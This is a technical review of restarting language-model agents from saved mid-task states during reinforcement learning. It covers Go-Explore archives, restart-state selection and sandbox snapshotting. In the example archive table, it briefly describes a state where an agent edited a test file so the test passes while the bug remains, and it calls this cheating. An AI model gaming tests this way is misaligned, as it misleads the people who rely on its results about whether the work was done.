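# Restarting agents mid-task to train them on faults that occur late

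## Why agents get little practice with late faults

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Much of their training uses software repair. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a production service that supplies sandboxes (isolated computer environments) for such training, describes the usual setup. The agent gets a bug description, a copy of the code repository and a sandbox, where it runs commands and changes files over many turns. When it stops, the training system extracts its changes, applies them in a second, clean sandbox and runs tests. The test result becomes the reward.

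Reinforcement learning uses that reward to update the model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each action in each state. A step is one model output, with the tool call it makes and the result it receives. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, and a rollout is a trajectory that the policy generates during training. The return is the total reward of an attempt, often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training makes the actions in better-than-average trajectories more likely and the actions in worse ones less likely.

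*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) formally defines such a task by its states, actions, transitions, rewards and start-state distribution, which gives the probability of an episode beginning in each state. Ordinary agent training begins every episode at the start of the task, but the definition also allows a trainer to begin some episodes from a restart state in the middle, with the earlier steps (the prefix) already in place. Doing so shifts which situations the policy learns to be good at.

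Here, a fault is an error in a tool, the environment or the agent's own work that the agent must notice and handle. A tool may time out, disappear, or return a wrong value in the right format. The last is hard to catch. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. A late fault occurs after most of the steps of the task. For example, a test runner might start to return stale results after a coding agent has spent forty steps finding and fixing a bug.

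Most failures may not begin with late faults. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure, and the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. But most of those runs were short (a median of 9 steps in the largest group), and a language model annotated them. There is also a selection effect, because if a run goes wrong at step 5 and never recovers, we can't see how the agent would have handled a fault at step 40.

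### What it costs to reach step 40

Suppose a task has 50 steps, with a fault at step 40. Each step succeeds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, and a run stops at its first error. A run must complete 39 steps without error to reach the fault, so only about 30% of runs get there (0.97^39 ≈ 0.305).

The other 70% also cost something. Counting both kinds, a run takes on average (1 − 0.97^39) / 0.03 = 23.2 steps before it either fails or reaches step 40. One arrival needs 1 / 0.305 = 3.28 runs on average, so the trainer pays 23.2 × 3.28 = 76 steps to get there once. Steps 40 to 50 add 11 more, which makes 87. From a restart state at step 40, the same practice costs 11 steps. That is a ratio of nearly eight to one, and it grows quickly with length: at the same reliability, one arrival at a fault at step 200 costs about 14,300 steps. (This growth is exponential; moving the starting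 point back in stages is an attempt to bring learning time closer to quadratic.)

These numbers rest on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot.

- The 11 steps assume that the practice continues to the end of the task even if the agent errs. If errors stop the run there too, the two costs are 85.5 and 9.5 steps.
- The restart state already exists. If the policy has to reach it once by ordinary runs, the trainer pays the 76 steps once. Eight continuations from that state then cost 20.5 steps each, still far below 87.
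- Saving and restoring are free. They aren't quite. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast sandbox checkpoints, lists 1 to 10 seconds to restore a container by committing and restarting it, and 120 to 700 milliseconds for a virtual-machine snapshot. Beside a step that runs a test suite this is little, but a trainer who saves after every step of every run will notice it.
- Every step costs the same, though late steps usually carry a longer context.

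The fixed 0.97 is more doubtful. It is a version of the constant-hazard model that Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each unit of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data behind both conclusions cannot settle the question because they compare different tasks. If some tasks are easier than others, the runs that last longest will mostly be on easy tasks, and the average hazard will seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. If errors do come early, fewer runs reach step 40 for the same overall success rate, but each failed run also wastes fewer steps, so the total number of steps needed for each run that reaches step 40 could rise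 or fall.

It is also doubtful that errors are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success on tasks of different lengths over 23,392 episodes and argues that errors cluster because agents tend to stick with a wrong hypothesis. Part of the evidence is that early failures are more common on longer tasks. For one model, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Clustered errors could explain this pattern, but it would also appear if long tasks were harder from the first step.

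The answer depends most on the assumption that a run stops at its first error, but agents do repair some of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues give a small model in which a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, the same rate as in the example, and a run with an error either recovers or fails for good. With their illustrative values for an agent that recovers well (a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of final failure at each step), about 77% of runs would reach step 40 clean, and the number of steps needed when starting from the beginning would fall from 87 to about 58. Restarts therefore save the most steps for policies that recover badly, which also most need the practice.

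Real runs are expensive enough for this to matter. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an open agent model called ROME, cites earlier measurements in which generating rollouts accounted for roughly 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning. One complete attempt at a research-replication task in *KLong* (2026) can take more than 12 hours. The measured gains from restarting are well short of eight to one, however. In *SPROUT* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on software tasks with restarts from saved states. A training step took 2.28 hours, compared with 3.77 without restarts, a saving of about 40%. The gap is partly due to their design, in which two of the eight attempts at each task still ran from the beginning and the other six started from points spread over the task, some of them presumably early.

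### When no run earns a reward

Cost is only one of the two problems that restarts address. The other is that the expensive runs may teach nothing at all.

Many agent trainers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of runs on the same task and computes an advantage for each run. The advantage measures how much better the run did than the policy's average, and is calculated as the run's return minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every run fails, every return equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, stress that the zero is exact, so averaging over more such groups does not help. A group in which every run succeeds also gives no training signal. For a task with success rate p and groups of G runs, *Knowledge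 in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of a group with no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The 50-step example shows how this differs from the cost problem. Here the ordinary steps keep their 0.97 chance of success, the chance of handling the fault varies, and the agent trains on groups of eight.

| Chance of handling the fault | Success from the beginning | Groups without signal | Success from step 40 | Groups without signal |
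|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 21.8% | 14% | 71.5% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 11.2% | 39% | 36.9% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% | 83% | 7.4% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 96% | 1.5% | 89% |

In the top row, the policy gets plenty of signal with or without a restart, so restarting mainly saves steps. Even there, 89% of the failed runs from the beginning end before the fault, so most of what the policy learns from failure concerns earlier steps. The restart helps most in the second row, where it removes nearly all of the empty groups. In the bottom row, each attempt still takes far fewer steps when restarted at step 40, but nine groups in ten remain empty because the fault itself is hard and the policy hardly ever gets past it. The trainer then needs to start the policy further on, with part of the fault already handled, or give it some form of help.

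An ablation by Liu and colleagues suggests the same, though it concerns search for solutions rather than training. On a benchmark of long coding tasks, one model solved 42.5% in a single attempt and 49.6% with restarts from chosen points in its failed runs. Most of the gain came when the search also supplied the first turn of each continuation, written with knowledge of why the earlier attempt had failed, which raised the figure to 85.8%.

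*Let It Flow* provides evidence in the other direction. On one training task, every run from the beginning failed. The researchers then used a reverse curriculum, starting runs near the end of a successful expert trajectory and moving the starting point back as the policy improved. Some runs succeeded at once, and the policy later began to solve the task from the beginning too. This is a single task, chosen because it was hard, but it clearly shows that restarts can provide a training signal where there was none.

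Empty groups are common on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text world. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured zero advantage in about 40% of the training batch. The problem is worst early in training, when the policy has the most to learn. Yang and colleagues followed one training run on the same benchmark and found no reward in 92.0% of the comparison groups at epoch 10 and in 43.6% at epoch 150. Their groups collect individual steps that share a state, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

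Before using restarts, a trainer should probably try the simplest remedy, which is to sample more runs per task. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, 112 tasks had failed all four of their trial runs, but with 16 runs per task, 70 of them produced at least one success and one failure. More sampling stops being enough when success requires a long chain of unlikely actions. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy picks the right action with probability ε at each of H states and a single mistake causes failure, the expected number of groups of K runs before the first success is at least ε^(−H) / K. For a policy that is right half the time on a chain of 20 steps, that means more than 131,000 groups of eight. Their remedy keeps the same starting point and, only in groups where every run failed, gives credit to runs that reached more new observations.

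### A trainer's reset and an agent's rewind

Two different operations go by names like "rollback" and "backtracking", and it is easy to take results about one for results about the other.

In a reset, the trainer returns the environment and the model's context to an earlier point and begins a new training episode there. The model continues from a history that already contains the first steps. It does not choose to reset and has no tool for doing so. *SERO* (2026) states that its trainer saves a snapshot (a copy of the simulator from which it can later restore the state) at every step, uses snapshots only during training and never includes them in the model's input. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also starts some runs from stored states in the middle of a puzzle, and updates the model only on the actions it generates after that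 point.

A rewind is an action that the agent takes while working. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents this action in four text games and simulations. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier state, writes a short note on what the abandoned attempt taught it, and continues from that state with the note in its context. Adding the action does little by itself. For an untrained model with a plain prompt, it slightly lowered success on all four tasks, for instance from 35.0% to 34.2% on ALFWorld. More elaborate prompting methods gave mixed results. With Reflexion, which has the model reflect on its failed attempts, success on ALFWorld rose from 38.0% to 42.1%. After the model was trained to rewind, success on MineSweeper rose from 58.8% without rewinding to 63.5% with it, and to 95.3% when the agent could make up to three attempts guided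 by its notes.

Some systems fall between these. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), a search program outside the agent restores a promising sandbox after a failed attempt and hands it to a new agent with an empty context. This happens while the system is solving a task, not in training, but the agent doesn't choose the restart and carries nothing over. In the work of Liu and colleagues, the policy helps choose the restart point, using a separate prompt that includes the test results. This is still a reset, because during an ordinary run the policy cannot see those results or go back.

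An agent trained with resets has to start at step 1 when somebody uses it, so the relevant test is a complete run without restarts. An agent trained to rewind still depends on an environment that can be returned to an earlier state, such as a test database. Wang and colleagues point out that a sent message can't be undone.

A trainer who wants to use resets to give an agent practice with late faults has to decide, roughly in this order, which states to restart from, how to save and restore the sandbox with its matching context, what fault exercise to build at those states, when to move the starting point, how to compute the update from the resulting runs, and how to check that the practice has not distorted the policy's behaviour on whole tasks.

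## Choosing the states to restart from

To train an agent on the stale test runner from the earlier example, a trainer needs a state from about step 38. The bug should be mostly fixed, the conversation should match the sandbox, and the agent must still be able to finish the task. Such a state can come from a demonstration by a human or a stronger model, an archive built by a search procedure that explores the task, or the policy's own earlier runs. These sources supply different states, and those that the policy would rarely reach by itself can distort what it learns.

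### Demonstrations

The idea predates language-model agents. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes an agent that started training at points a human player had reached in some of the hardest Atari games. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), the trainer picked a demonstration, drew one of its states uniformly at random and began an episode there. A survey, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), gives the example of an agent learning a backflip, which can practise the later phases immediately if it starts from demonstration states.

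Sampling restart states uniformly isn't always enough. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that the starting point had to move gradually from the end of the demonstration to its beginning for the agent to benefit from the demonstration at all.

Taking restart states from demonstrations requires someone who can already do the task and a simulator that the trainer can reset to any state in the recording. If the recording is only a text log of tool calls, the trainer has to rerun the calls in a fresh sandbox and save states along the way. One successful 50-step demonstration gives about ten states past step 40, even for a policy that has never got beyond step 10.

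A competent demonstrator seldom leaves half of a wrong fix in the repository or bases the conversation on a mistaken idea of where the bug is. Demonstrations are therefore a poor source of faults in the agent's own work, but they suit faults that come from outside, such as the stale test runner, because the trainer can add those to any good late state.

### Go-Explore and the two problems it addresses

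Go-Explore builds its collection of states by search. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) introduced it for games in which an agent must take hundreds of precise actions between rewards. The usual method for such games was intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely visited. The researchers suspected that two problems limited this method.

The first problem is called detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The agent has already used up the novelty reward on the path to the unexplored half of the west maze, so it has no incentive to return, and its network has probably forgotten the way.

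The other problem, derailment, arises when the agent tries to return to a promising place. Most algorithms mix random actions into the whole episode so that the agent explores, but those actions also knock it off the path it knows. If 5% of actions are random and each of these is a mistake, the agent completes a path of 100 precise actions in 0.6% of attempts (0.95^100). The language-model agent in the earlier 50-step example has a similar problem reaching step 40.

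Go-Explore stores promising states in an archive so that the agent cannot forget them, and returns to them before exploring further. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the full version. The archive at first contains only the start of the game, and the program then repeats five steps.

1. **Select a cell.** A cell is a group of similar states, with one saved state to represent it. The program picks cells at random with weight 1/√(C + 1), where C counts the exploration rounds that have visited the cell, so seldom-visited cells come up more often.
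2. **Return to it.** The program restores the saved state of the game emulator, with no exploration on the way.
3. **Explore from there.** It takes 100 random actions in an Atari game, or 30 in the robot task described below. In Atari it repeats the previous action 95% of the time, which keeps the agent moving in one direction.
4. **Map the new states to cells.** It shrinks each game image to a small greyscale picture, and images that look the same at that size share a cell. The 2019 version used 11 × 8 pixels. The 2021 version adjusts the size as exploration proceeds.
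5. **Update the archive.** A state in a new cell goes into the archive with the list of actions that led to it. If the cell is already there, the new state replaces the old one only when its path scored higher or was shorter.

After this search comes a second phase, robustification, which trains a policy to play well under randomness. It uses the best trajectories as demonstrations for the backward algorithm, a form of reverse curriculum. Some of the 2021 scores were:

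| Game | Average human | Previous best | Best found in exploration | After robustification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

These were large gains in 2021, but most games took 30 billion frames, including the ten exploration runs that supplied the demonstrations. The "previous best" column also leaves out algorithms that researchers had tested only in easier, nearly deterministic versions of the games. One of these, Agent57, reached human level on all the Atari games at about the same time.

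The robot experiment is a cleaner test of the archive. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a given shelf, and it received a reward only when the object was there. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Adding an intrinsic reward based on the same cells didn't help, even over two billion frames. Go-Explore's exploration phase reliably found successful trajectories within 20 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues report that 99% of robustification runs (198 of 200) ended in a reliable policy. Robustification took much more training than exploration, with runs needing up to two billion further frames each.

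### A trajectory is not yet a policy

When the program returns to a cell by restoring the emulator, no network learns how to get there. The exploration phase produces a list of actions joined from many short bursts of random play, and the list works only if the game responds exactly the same way each time.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. With restored states, the robot can dash into a gap between two cars, save, and try again from there until it finds the next gap. It eventually gets across, and because this route is shorter than the one over the overpass, it replaces the overpass route in the archive. But the cars move differently in every episode, and there may be no policy that can cross that way reliably.

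A coding agent could have the same problem. Suppose a package download succeeds one time in twenty. Once a search has saved the state after a successful download, every later restart begins with the package installed, and the policy is never trained to handle a failed download.

Gravitar may be a case of this, though the figures can't establish it. The exploration score is the highest end-of-game score found in each run, averaged over 50 runs, in an emulator without randomness. The score after robustification is the trained policy's mean over 1,000 games, averaged over five training runs. Those games began with up to 30 idle actions, and at every later step there was a 25% chance that the emulator would repeat the previous action instead of taking the new one. Some of the drop could therefore come from comparing a best score with a mean, from the added randomness, or from imperfect training.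 Still, scores rose in seven of the eleven games under the same change of conditions. They fell by 3% in Solaris, 26% in Venture and 43% in Gravitar, though the trained policy in Gravitar still scored almost twice the previous best.

According to the paper, the rises have two explanations. Reinforcement learning is better than random search at picking up small rewards, and each training run could draw on trajectories from ten exploration runs.

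Policy-based Go-Explore does not restore saved states. It trains a policy that takes a target cell as part of its input. To reach a distant cell, the agent follows the best known chain of cells, earning a reward of 1 for each cell along the way and 3 for the last. It then explores, taking random actions half of the time and following the policy the other half. By the end of training, the policy was finding about four times as many new cells as random actions. Because the policy has to reach every cell again under randomness, a lucky highway crossing gives it little lasting advantage, and the variant needs no robustification phase.

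This takes many steps. With cells defined by the agent's position and similar game knowledge, the policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. The version with restored states and robustification, given the same kind of knowledge, averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. The policy-based scores were still rising when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. For a language-model agent, the policy-based approach means running the task from the beginning each time, which restarts are meant to avoid. A compromise is to start most runs from restored states and the rest from the beginning, as in the training design by Liu and colleagues.

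*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) also restores saved states but does not use cells. Its method runs several copies of the game in parallel. When one copy dies, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the most reward or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar state. If all the copies die together, they go back between 1 and 20 saved states, because the cause may lie well before the death. Mhammedi and Cohan claim the best results by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. This search also produces only trajectories, so a policy has to be learned afterwards through backward training.

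### Archives for language-model agents

Classic Go-Explore depends on hand-written rules about which states are worth keeping and revisiting. Nobody has good rules like these for a conversation or a repository. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to make these decisions instead. GPT-4 picks the most promising state from a list of archived states, chooses the actions to take from there, and then judges whether each new state is interesting enough to keep. It is also given a list of the actions it has already tried from the selected state.

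On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, this method solved all 100 problems with 70.8% fewer operations than depth-first search. In a text maze called Coin Collector, it was the only method tested that found the solution. The ablations are more useful here because each replaces one decision with an unintelligent rule. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Variant | Game of 24 | Grid world | Cooking game |
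|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random choice of action | 68 | 24 | 0 |

The last two columns rest on 25 runs each, with intervals of up to 20 points either way, so the order of the middle rows in those columns means little. Random actions clearly did the most damage. That is encouraging for a trainer, since the policy already picks sensible actions and the archive only has to supply starting points. Filtering also limits the size of the archive, which grew about eight times larger without it in the grid world.

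Lu and colleagues look for solutions and do not train the model, so "promising" means something different for them than it would in training. A state from which the policy nearly always succeeds is very promising for search but gives almost no training signal. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticises the word as ill-defined even for search, and has the model judge states against a summary of what it has learned about the game from all runs so far.

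Evidence from coding tasks is less favourable. In *Returning to Development States*, the search program described earlier, which hands a restored sandbox to a new agent, succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts. Plain retries with the same budget of a million tokens succeeded in 17 of 25. The first author works for a company that sells sandbox snapshots, so a bias toward snapshots can't explain the result. But the test covered only five tasks and one small model, and the search had to split its budget between a first run and its continuations.

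Two of the reasons given for the loss may not be problems for a trainer. First, the new agent got the files but not the previous agent's understanding, and in one case it used about 190,000 tokens where a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. A trainer can restore the conversation along with the sandbox, which should remove most of that extra work. Second, the program often restored a plausible but wrong partial fix, and the new agent kept editing around it without questioning it. This hurts a search program, but it gives a trainer a ready-made fault in the agent's own work, provided the agent can still repair it.

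The remaining reason also applies to trainers. Early versions of the program treated package installation, or an agent's claim that it had finished, as strong signs of progress, so the archive filled with states that were easy to recognise but useless to continue from. One safeguard is to build only on states that have passed a check. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) describes an agent that optimises low-level programs for reinforcement learning and keeps an archive of versions. After each audit, the agent may continue from a verified version, plan to merge it with another, store it for later or abandon the line of work. If a new version fails, the agent must return to a verified parent. This suits optimisation, but an archive of only verified states contains few mistakes to practise on.

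Other systems let the model choose where to return while it works. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives the agent a list of checkpoints with a short summary of each step. In *Planarian* (2026), a game-playing model scored 15 times as much in Mario within 100 steps when it could return to saved states, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. These are rewinds in the sense of the previous section, so the scores provide little evidence about training. *AgentRewind*'s summaries could still help a trainer who wants a model to pick restart states from a list.

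### What could serve as a cell

An emulator's saved memory contains the full state of a game, but a coding agent's state has more parts. *Belayer* (2026) defines it as the logged model context, the file system and the runtime (such as running processes), all captured at the same point between two actions. An archive entry has to hold all of these, or the restored context may include edits that the sandbox lacks. The cell is only a short description that determines which entries count as the same.

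Exact equality is useless as a label because two runs that make the same fix will differ in timestamps, log files and the wording of the conversation, so every state would get its own cell. *Learning to Explore* (2026) faces this problem when it groups states to compute advantages. Histories differ so much, even where the environment is identical, that grouping by the complete state is infeasible, so the method instead uses the environment state and the number of times the agent has revisited it. A label can also be too coarse. A web page's address, for example, leaves out filled-in forms and tab switches, which *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) notes are lost when an agent goes back to the address alone. In a repository, a label made from the Git diff would put two states in the same cell even if only one of them had a migrated database.

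*CUA-Master* (2026), a system for agents that operate a desktop, stores a signature with each snapshot that includes the active applications, the window layout and the relevant files. It uses them for retries, but something similar could label cells. For a coding task, a reasonable label might combine the modules the agent has changed, the tests that fail and the important state outside the repository. A small archive for the example task could then look like this, with selection by the Go-Explore weight:

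| Cell | Saved at step | Visits | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing changed, bug not reproduced | 0 | 24 | 9% |
| B: nothing changed, a new test reproduces the bug | 12 | 15 | 11% |
| C: parser changed, two older tests fail | 26 | 8 | 15% |
| D: parser changed, all tests pass, database not migrated | 38 | 3 | 22% |
| E: test file changed so that the new test passes, bug still there | 31 | 0 | 44% |

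The trainer wants cell D for the stale test runner, because the agent has one job left there and will rely on the tests to confirm it. The rule gives more weight to cell E, where the agent has cheated, only because no exploration round has visited it. This wastes little in a fast emulator, since the weight falls with each visit, but it wastes more when every step requires a model call. Cell E might also be useful as practice in noticing and undoing a bad shortcut, but the trainer should include it knowingly and for that reason.

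These labels leave out the conversation, which for most purposes belongs only in the entry. But when the aim is to practice handling faults, it may be worth adding a label for whether the agent has already seen a sign of the fault. An agent that has noticed two contradictory test results is in a different situation from one that has seen nothing odd, even if their files are identical.

Go-Explore's replacement rule also needs changing. When paths to a cell are equally good, it keeps the shortest, so if another run reached cell D at step 19, the program would discard the step-38 entry. The sandbox would be equivalent, but the long context, with its dead ends and old test output, would be lost, and that context may be much of what makes a late fault hard. A trainer should probably keep several entries per cell, including long ones.

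To find a suitable level of detail, Ecoffet and colleagues score each candidate image size on a sample of recent states. The score is H / L, with

L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

Here n is the number of cells that the candidate produces, and T is the target number of cells, set as a fixed fraction of the sample size. H measures how evenly the states spread over the cells, and equals 1 when every cell holds the same share. For a sample of 1,000 agent states and a target of 100 cells, a label that produced 950 cells could score at most 0.32, one that produced 5 cells at most 0.72, and one that produced 120 at most 0.91. The score penalizes labels that are far too fine or too coarse, but it doesn't measure whether they are meaningful. Labeling each state with a random number from 1 to 100 would score almost perfectly, so someone still has to check what the cells contain.

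### The policy's own runs

The simplest source of restart states is the training run itself. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) kept a memory of states the agent had visited and took 10% of all training steps from episodes that began in one of those states. They tried sampling the states uniformly, favoring those where the agent's value estimate had been most wrong, and sampling from the highest-scoring episodes. On simulated movement tasks, they saw improvements over plain PPO in every case, and the gains were largest on the hard exploration problems.

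Restarting from states saved during the policy's own runs requires no expert, only the ability to save and restore. It also gives the most realistic prefixes, because the policy wrote them, although they go out of date as the policy changes. However, it can only supply late states if runs get that far. At the earlier example's reliability of 0.97 per step, about 95% of groups of eight runs contain at least one that reaches step 40 cleanly. At 0.90 per step, only 12% do.

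An archive of saved states helps even if the policy does all the exploring. If the policy has a 0.90 chance of getting each step right, reaching step 40 without an error takes about 600 steps on average when every attempt starts from the beginning. If the trainer saves a clean state after every ten steps and continues from the furthest one, it takes about 72. This assumes that the trainer can tell a clean state from a spoiled one, which is the selection problem again. The policy also still reaches that state in only 1.6% of its ordinary runs, so the trainer gives it far more practice there than those runs would.

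Tavakoli and colleagues point out that keeping only the best episodes causes a problem when goals differ between episodes. An easy goal gives high returns, so its states fill the memory and the agent practises it even more. To prevent this, they limit how many restarted episodes the memory can hold for each original one. A trainer with thousands of coding tasks would need a similar limit per task.

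A successful run shows that the task could be solved from every state on its path, so those states are good places to add an external fault. Failed runs contain the policy's own mistakes and represent them more faithfully than any other source. It is less clear how useful failed runs are for late steps, because in those that Wang and colleagues traced, the first fault usually came early. Many late states from failed runs will therefore contain an old mistake, and restarting there lets the agent practise finding a mistake long after making it.

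Most systems that restart from failures are designed to remove the mistake. *CUA-Master*, for example, restores the latest valid snapshot before the error, retries from there and keeps only the most efficient successful branch. The policy can learn from this how to avoid the error, but it gets no practice repairing it. To provide that practice, the trainer has to restore a snapshot taken after the error.

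Finding the right snapshot is hard in either case. *SetupX* (2026), a paper on agents that install the software a repository needs, describes fixes that appear to work but cause a conflict several steps later. The last snapshot before the visible failure then already contains the bad fix, so the paper's agent can return to any earlier snapshot in the stack, including ones from before several failed repairs.

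A spoiled snapshot is useful for training only if the agent can still recover from it. Mhammedi and Cohan use the term "doom states" for states in which failure has not happened yet but no policy can avoid it. A coding agent that has deleted the only copy of a data file is in a doom state, and restarts from that state give a return of zero whatever the agent does.

*SimPT* (2026), a system for training robot models in simulation, has a procedure that would screen out many states from which the task can no longer be finished. It keeps the latest snapshot from each stage of the policy's run. After a failure, a programmed expert tries to finish the task from the most advanced stage, then if necessary from earlier ones, and finally from the beginning. SimPT does this to collect corrections, but the first snapshot from which the expert succeeds is also a late state that the policy reached by itself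 and that is known to be solvable. If the expert fails, the state may be unsolvable or just too hard for that expert. For coding tasks, a stronger model could replace the expert, which would require a few extra continuations per snapshot.

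## Saving and restoring an agent's sandbox

A good restart state is useful only if the trainer can put the agent back into it. Suppose the conversation at step 38 mentions a test server that the agent started at step 20, but the restored sandbox has no such process. The agent's next command then fails for a reason unrelated to the task or the planned exercise, and the policy learns from the failure anyway. *Belayer* gives an example from ordinary training, in which an infrastructure failure put an out-of-memory error into a tool result. The model mistook the error for a problem in the task and changed its next action, so the real bug stayed hidden.

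### What a snapshot must contain

Belayer's three-part definition of an agent's state, written in symbols for the prefix after step k, is

P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k).

Here L_k is the context, F_k the files and R_k the runtime, which includes the memory and open files of the running processes.

A snapshot needs to include the conversation, the state of the program that runs the agent, and the files. The conversation is easy to save because it is only a log, but the trainer should store the exact tokens, since converting the text into tokens again can give a slightly different sequence. The program's state includes things like the number of steps left. The files include installed packages, build products and caches, many of them outside the repository. Belayer leaves out outside services because it assumes a sandbox that blocks writes to anything beyond the container.

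*DeltaBox* explains why the sandbox's files and processes have to be restored together. If the trainer restores only the files, a process that is still running keeps newer file contents in its memory. Suppose a test server loaded the parser at step 45, and the trainer then returns the files to step 38. The server goes on testing the step-45 parser, which is no longer on disk. This is the same fault as the stale test runner in the earlier example, but here it happens by accident. Restoring an old process next to newer files is just as bad.

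To save a checkpoint, Belayer waits until no command is running and the agent needs the model's next output. It then pauses every process in the container, archives the changed files, and saves the processes. It marks the checkpoint as ready only if both the files and the processes were saved successfully. To restore a checkpoint, it puts the files in place before starting the processes.

### Replaying the recorded actions

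The simplest method is to keep a list of the agent's commands and run them again in a clean sandbox, without saving any sandbox state. The list takes up almost no space, and the method works on any machine. The reverse curriculum used for ROME, for instance, rebuilt its starting points by replaying an expert's steps.

Replaying the agent's commands can rebuild both files and processes, but only if every command has the same effect as before. An installer may fetch a newer package version, a test may time out on a busier machine, and a command that sent an email will send it again. Comparing each new output with the recorded one catches some of these differences.

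Restoring a sandbox by replay takes longer as the prefix grows. DeltaBox measured 14.2 seconds per restore by replay in searches at most 15 steps deep. Rerunning the earlier commands took 51% of that time, and restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes took 45%.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, also consider undoing an agent's actions one by one in reverse order, but reject this as a general method because many actions, such as deleting a file or sending a network request, have no inverse.

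### Git and container layers

Git can usually return source files to an earlier version within a second, but it doesn't change untracked files, installed packages or running processes.

A container's file system is a stack of read-only layers with one writable layer on top, which holds everything the agent has changed. Saving that layer saves packages and build products as well as source code. Xu and colleagues timed a save plus a restore with Docker, a common container program, on a 56-core server. It took 0.4 seconds with no changed files, 5.1 seconds with 1 GB of them and 6.9 seconds with 2 GB. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's production platform, which lets an agent that is building a training task save its disk changes at any point and restore them later as a new sandbox.

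This method loses everything in memory. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, lists the shell's context, running services, background jobs and network connections among the things lost. This matters little if the agent's tools open a new shell for every command and it never starts a background service.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, whose method trains on several continuations of the same state, used file-layer snapshots for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub bugs. They report these times:

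| Environment | One snapshot | Average rollout |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 42 ms | 11.4 s |
| ALFWorld | 138 ms | 9.1 s |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,920 ms | 182 s |

Taking four snapshots per rollout would add about 4% on SWE-bench, which is easily acceptable. But the method's proofs assume that a restored state behaves like the original, and a file-layer snapshot meets this assumption only if no process left running from the prefix affects later steps. The ALFWorld snapshots avoid this problem because they include the simulator's own state.

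### Saving processes with CRIU

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that writes a running process to disk, including its memory and its table of open files, and can later restart it from that copy. Xu and colleagues measured 0.76 seconds to save and restore a process with 1 GB of memory, and 1.45 seconds with 2 GB. CRIU reopens files by path instead of saving their contents, so the trainer has to restore matching files before restarting the process.

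Belayer saves and restores a sandbox by pairing CRIU with the container's writable layer. In a simulated test with 128 trajectories and a 1% chance of container failure at each step, saving after every action on solid-state disks lengthened the run by 12.5%. Saving after every third action lengthened it by 6.3%, and timing saves to balance the risk of losing work against the delay from saving lengthened it by 2.1%. On a hard-disk set-up, saving after every action lengthened the run by 277%. These percentages include time lost to failures, so the delay from saving alone is smaller. They may also be provisional, because the table's caption still contains the word "REDO".

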